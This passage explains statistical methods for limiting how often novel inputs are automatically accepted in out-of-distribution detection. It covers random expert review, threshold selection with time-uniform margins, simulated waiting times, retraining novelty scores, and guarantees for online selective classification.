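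Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, 2024) therefore also send a random fraction of accepted inputs to experts. They sent 20% in their experiments, so each novel input found this way counted as five. In the four-group example, experts would find about 70 accepted novel inputs, which gives the correct estimate of 350. But they would have to check 1,546 inputs on top of the 2,270 that the rule already declines.

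The method begins by sending every input to an expert. It then uses the least strict threshold for which the estimated novel acceptance rate, plus a margin for sampling error, is within a limit such as 5%. Vishwakarma and colleagues use a margin wide enough to hold at all times and for all thresholds simultaneously. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow, because someone who checks it after every input will eventually see a misleadingly low estimate.

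The limit on novel acceptance doesn't depend on π, but the waiting time does. The next table gives average waiting times from their simulations with a 5% limit.

| Novel share | Inputs before the first automatic answer | Inputs until novel acceptance stays within 2.5 points of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 |

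In every row, the first automatic answer comes after about 354 novel inputs. If the share is 1%, experts would have to review about 35,000 inputs before then. For a survey that collects 300,000 descriptions a year, that is about six weeks of entirely manual work.

Even these times depend on a margin that Vishwakarma and colleagues tuned by simulation. With 100 candidate thresholds and the same 20% chance of failure, the margin in their theorem would require roughly 14,000 novel inputs before the first automatic answer. The simulations suggest the smaller, tuned margin works, but the proof doesn't cover it.

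A fixed limit on novel acceptance can also raise the expected loss when novel inputs are rare. In the four-group example, a 5% limit means declining B, C and D even at a share of 1%, when declining only B and D gives a lower expected loss. An operator could use the same expert labels to estimate the expected loss of each rule directly, since the labels show how many inputs are novel and which groups they fall in.

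*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the expert labels to retrain the novelty score as well as to move the threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a novel share of 20%, both this method and moving the threshold alone kept novel acceptance below 5% while the novel inputs stayed the same. Retraining was slower at first but eventually improved familiar acceptance by more than 40% when both methods started from the Energy score. Because experts confirm each novel example, retraining also avoids the problem Balachandran found in detectors that learn from their own predictions.

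Retraining can make a score temporarily worse than a fixed one when the kind of novel input changes. After the novel images switched from photographs of places to CIFAR-100, the retrained score initially exceeded the 5% limit by more than the fixed score did, because it had specialized in the earlier images. It recovered as experts labelled the new images. Using only recent labels speeds up recovery but leaves fewer labels for the estimate, so the margin must be wider.

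*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee that holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The method starts with a list of candidate rules, sends some extra inputs to review at random, and discards any rule found to make a mistake. Ignoring constants and the number of candidate rules, a stream of 10,000 inputs could involve about 100 mistakes and 100 extra reviews, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra reviews. No method can improve on this trade-off in general.

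However, the extra reviews are counted relative to the best rule that never makes a mistake. In the four-group example, the classifier is wrong on 2% of familiar inputs even in group A, so over a long stream the only rule that never makes a mistake is one that declines every input.
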